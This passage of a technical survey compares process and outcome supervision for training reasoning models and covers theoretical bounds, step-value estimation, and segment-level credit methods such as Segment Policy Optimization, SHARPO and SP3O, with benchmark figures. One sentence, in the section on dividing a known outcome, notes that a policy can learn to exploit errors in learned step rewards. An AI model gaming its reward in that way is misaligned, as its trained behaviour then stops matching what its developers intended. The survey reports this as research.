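| Five examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Step labels made no clear difference once the model had learned from human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as a form of process supervision. Annotators often disagreed about the reasoning, so small gaps in the last column mean little. Surprisingly, the reward models trained on outcome labels agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels.

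*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the explanation that when the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, a model can predict outcomes well only by picking up information about the steps. The model may learn little about the steps if this link is weak, for example because wrong steps often lead to right answers.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people grade every step of solutions to harder problems. They used the grades to train a verifier, a model that picks the best of many solutions. It did about 8% better than a verifier trained on outcomes, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The two studies left unclear whether step labels contain information that outcomes cannot provide, or whether the methods for learning from outcomes were not good enough.

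### Whether step labels are necessary

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue for the second explanation. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories with only a total reward for each. It fits per-step rewards to the totals by regression, then uses them to estimate the return of a new policy. With totals between 0 and 1, the error in that estimate is at most a constant times

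H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

with probability 1 − δ. Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of trajectories and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient C measures how well the recordings cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recordings contain that action in that state.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the recorded actions were chosen at random, and the state is just the step number. If a policy follows one fixed sequence of actions, that whole sequence appears in only about one recording in a million, but each action in it appears in half of them, so C is only 2. Researchers had expected the error to depend on how rarely the whole sequence appears.

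The much smaller figure is enough because many trajectories pass through the same state, so the same endings follow different beginnings. If the fitted rewards were too high for some beginnings and not for others, the endings would have to cancel the difference to keep the totals correct. A shared ending cannot do this for both kinds of beginning, so the errors show up in the totals.

This argument fails for text when each token is a step. The state then contains everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. In the example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for DPO, a popular method that trains language models directly on preferences. Their theorem is therefore good evidence that robots can learn from totals, but weak evidence that language models can.

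Even where C is small, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories to keep the bound constant. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, but a single wrong step can ruin a proof. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis to other ways of combining steps and finds conditions under which learning remains feasible.

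A learner that has to explore for itself can need step rewards much more. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows with d² if the learner sees a reward after each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals under stronger assumptions. It has to estimate rewards and values together, because a learner that fits the reward first can get stuck collecting uninformative data.

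Developers can avoid paying for step labels by having the model finish a solution many times from each step and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that it matters how these success rates are turned into rewards. The advantage of each step under any policy is a valid reward, because the advantages a new policy collects add up, on average, to its improvement over the old one. Action values can fail because they count the same future success again at every step. In the corridor, a robot rewarded with action values would get 97 for stepping left from cell 3 and 98 for stepping right from cell 2, so it would pace between the two cells.

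### Dividing a known outcome

Yin and colleagues learn a reward, as do Wu and colleagues in their question-answering system and Uesato and colleagues in their methods that use reward models. When a program can check the final answer, a method can instead keep the known outcome and only divide the credit for it. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome checks are reliable but give little detail, while learned step rewards give more detail but can be biased, and a policy can learn to exploit their errors.

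GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, uses the outcome without dividing it. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, instead estimate an advantage for each segment:

advantage = V(after the segment) − V(before it)

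Here V is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Their method for short solutions estimates V from nine sampled continuations. If three of nine succeed from the start of a segment and six of nine from its end, the segment's advantage is +0.33. When success rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.24, but training averages this noise over many segments.

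They cut the text so that each segment contains five tokens to which the model gave a low probability, since the reasoning could have gone another way at those points. Only these tokens receive the segment's advantage, and the rest are masked out.

On grade-school problems, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 56.7% accuracy with segment advantages and the mask, against 45.7% with GRPO. Adding only the mask to GRPO raised its accuracy to 53.6%. Segment advantages improved accuracy by 9.3 points when neither method used the mask and by 3.1 when both did, so the gains from the two changes overlap. Segments with two low-probability tokens did slightly better than those with five, and segments with 100 did much worse.

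Sampling continuations from every cut takes too much computation for long solutions, so Guo and colleagues also arrange the samples in a tree. The model writes six openings, continues each in six ways and finishes each of those in six ways. A segment's value is the success rate of the solutions that contain it, and its advantage compares that value with the values of the other segments that follow the same text. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with limits of up to about 4,000 tokens.

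| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Segment tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The advantage nearly disappears when the model can use many tokens. The segment method seems mainly to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which saves computation but helps it solve few additional problems.

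Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SHARPO*, divide credit in agents' tasks without sampling extra continuations. Their segments are units such as a passage of reasoning or an action. If one attempt in a GRPO group succeeds, they show it to a copy of the model, which then acts as a teacher for the failed attempts. For each segment of a failed attempt, they calculate Δ, the average difference per token between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the original model give it. The segment's weight is

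w = 2 / (1 + exp(Δ))

with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a shopping agent searches well but selects the wrong option, and the attempt gets an advantage of −1. If Δ is 0.3 for the search and −0.3 for the selection, the weighted advantages are −0.85 and −1.15. The search still gets a penalty, but a smaller one.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SHARPO succeeded on 84.9% of household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld and 75.3% of tasks in the shopping benchmark WebShop. GRPO succeeded on 70.6% and 66.1%. The best competing method, which gives each token inside a segment its own weight, reached 78.1% and 69.3%. These are averages over three runs with 128 test tasks.

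This gain may come more from adjusting for segment length than from the teacher's hindsight judgement. SHARPO also gives shorter segments more weight, which favours short actions over long passages of reasoning, then blends the result with the original advantage. In the setting that did best on ALFWorld, the teacher can change the advantage of a segment of average length by at most 1%, while the length adjustment alone can lower an advantage by 4% or raise it by 15%.

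*SP3O* updates the policy directly from preferences between segments, without learning a reward or dividing a known one. In its language test, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, learned to write less toxic continuations of prompts. A toxicity classifier made all the choices, comparing single sentences for SP3O and whole continuations for two other methods, P3O and Online DPO.

With continuations of 64 tokens, SP3O and P3O performed about equally well, and both beat Online DPO. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two slowed down. A longer continuation contains more sentences, so it gives SP3O more pairs, although the evaluator reads about the same amount of text for each method. Toxicity suits this approach because a reader can often recognise it in a single sentence. Comparing single sentences would not reveal a contradiction between the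 first and last paragraphs of an essay.
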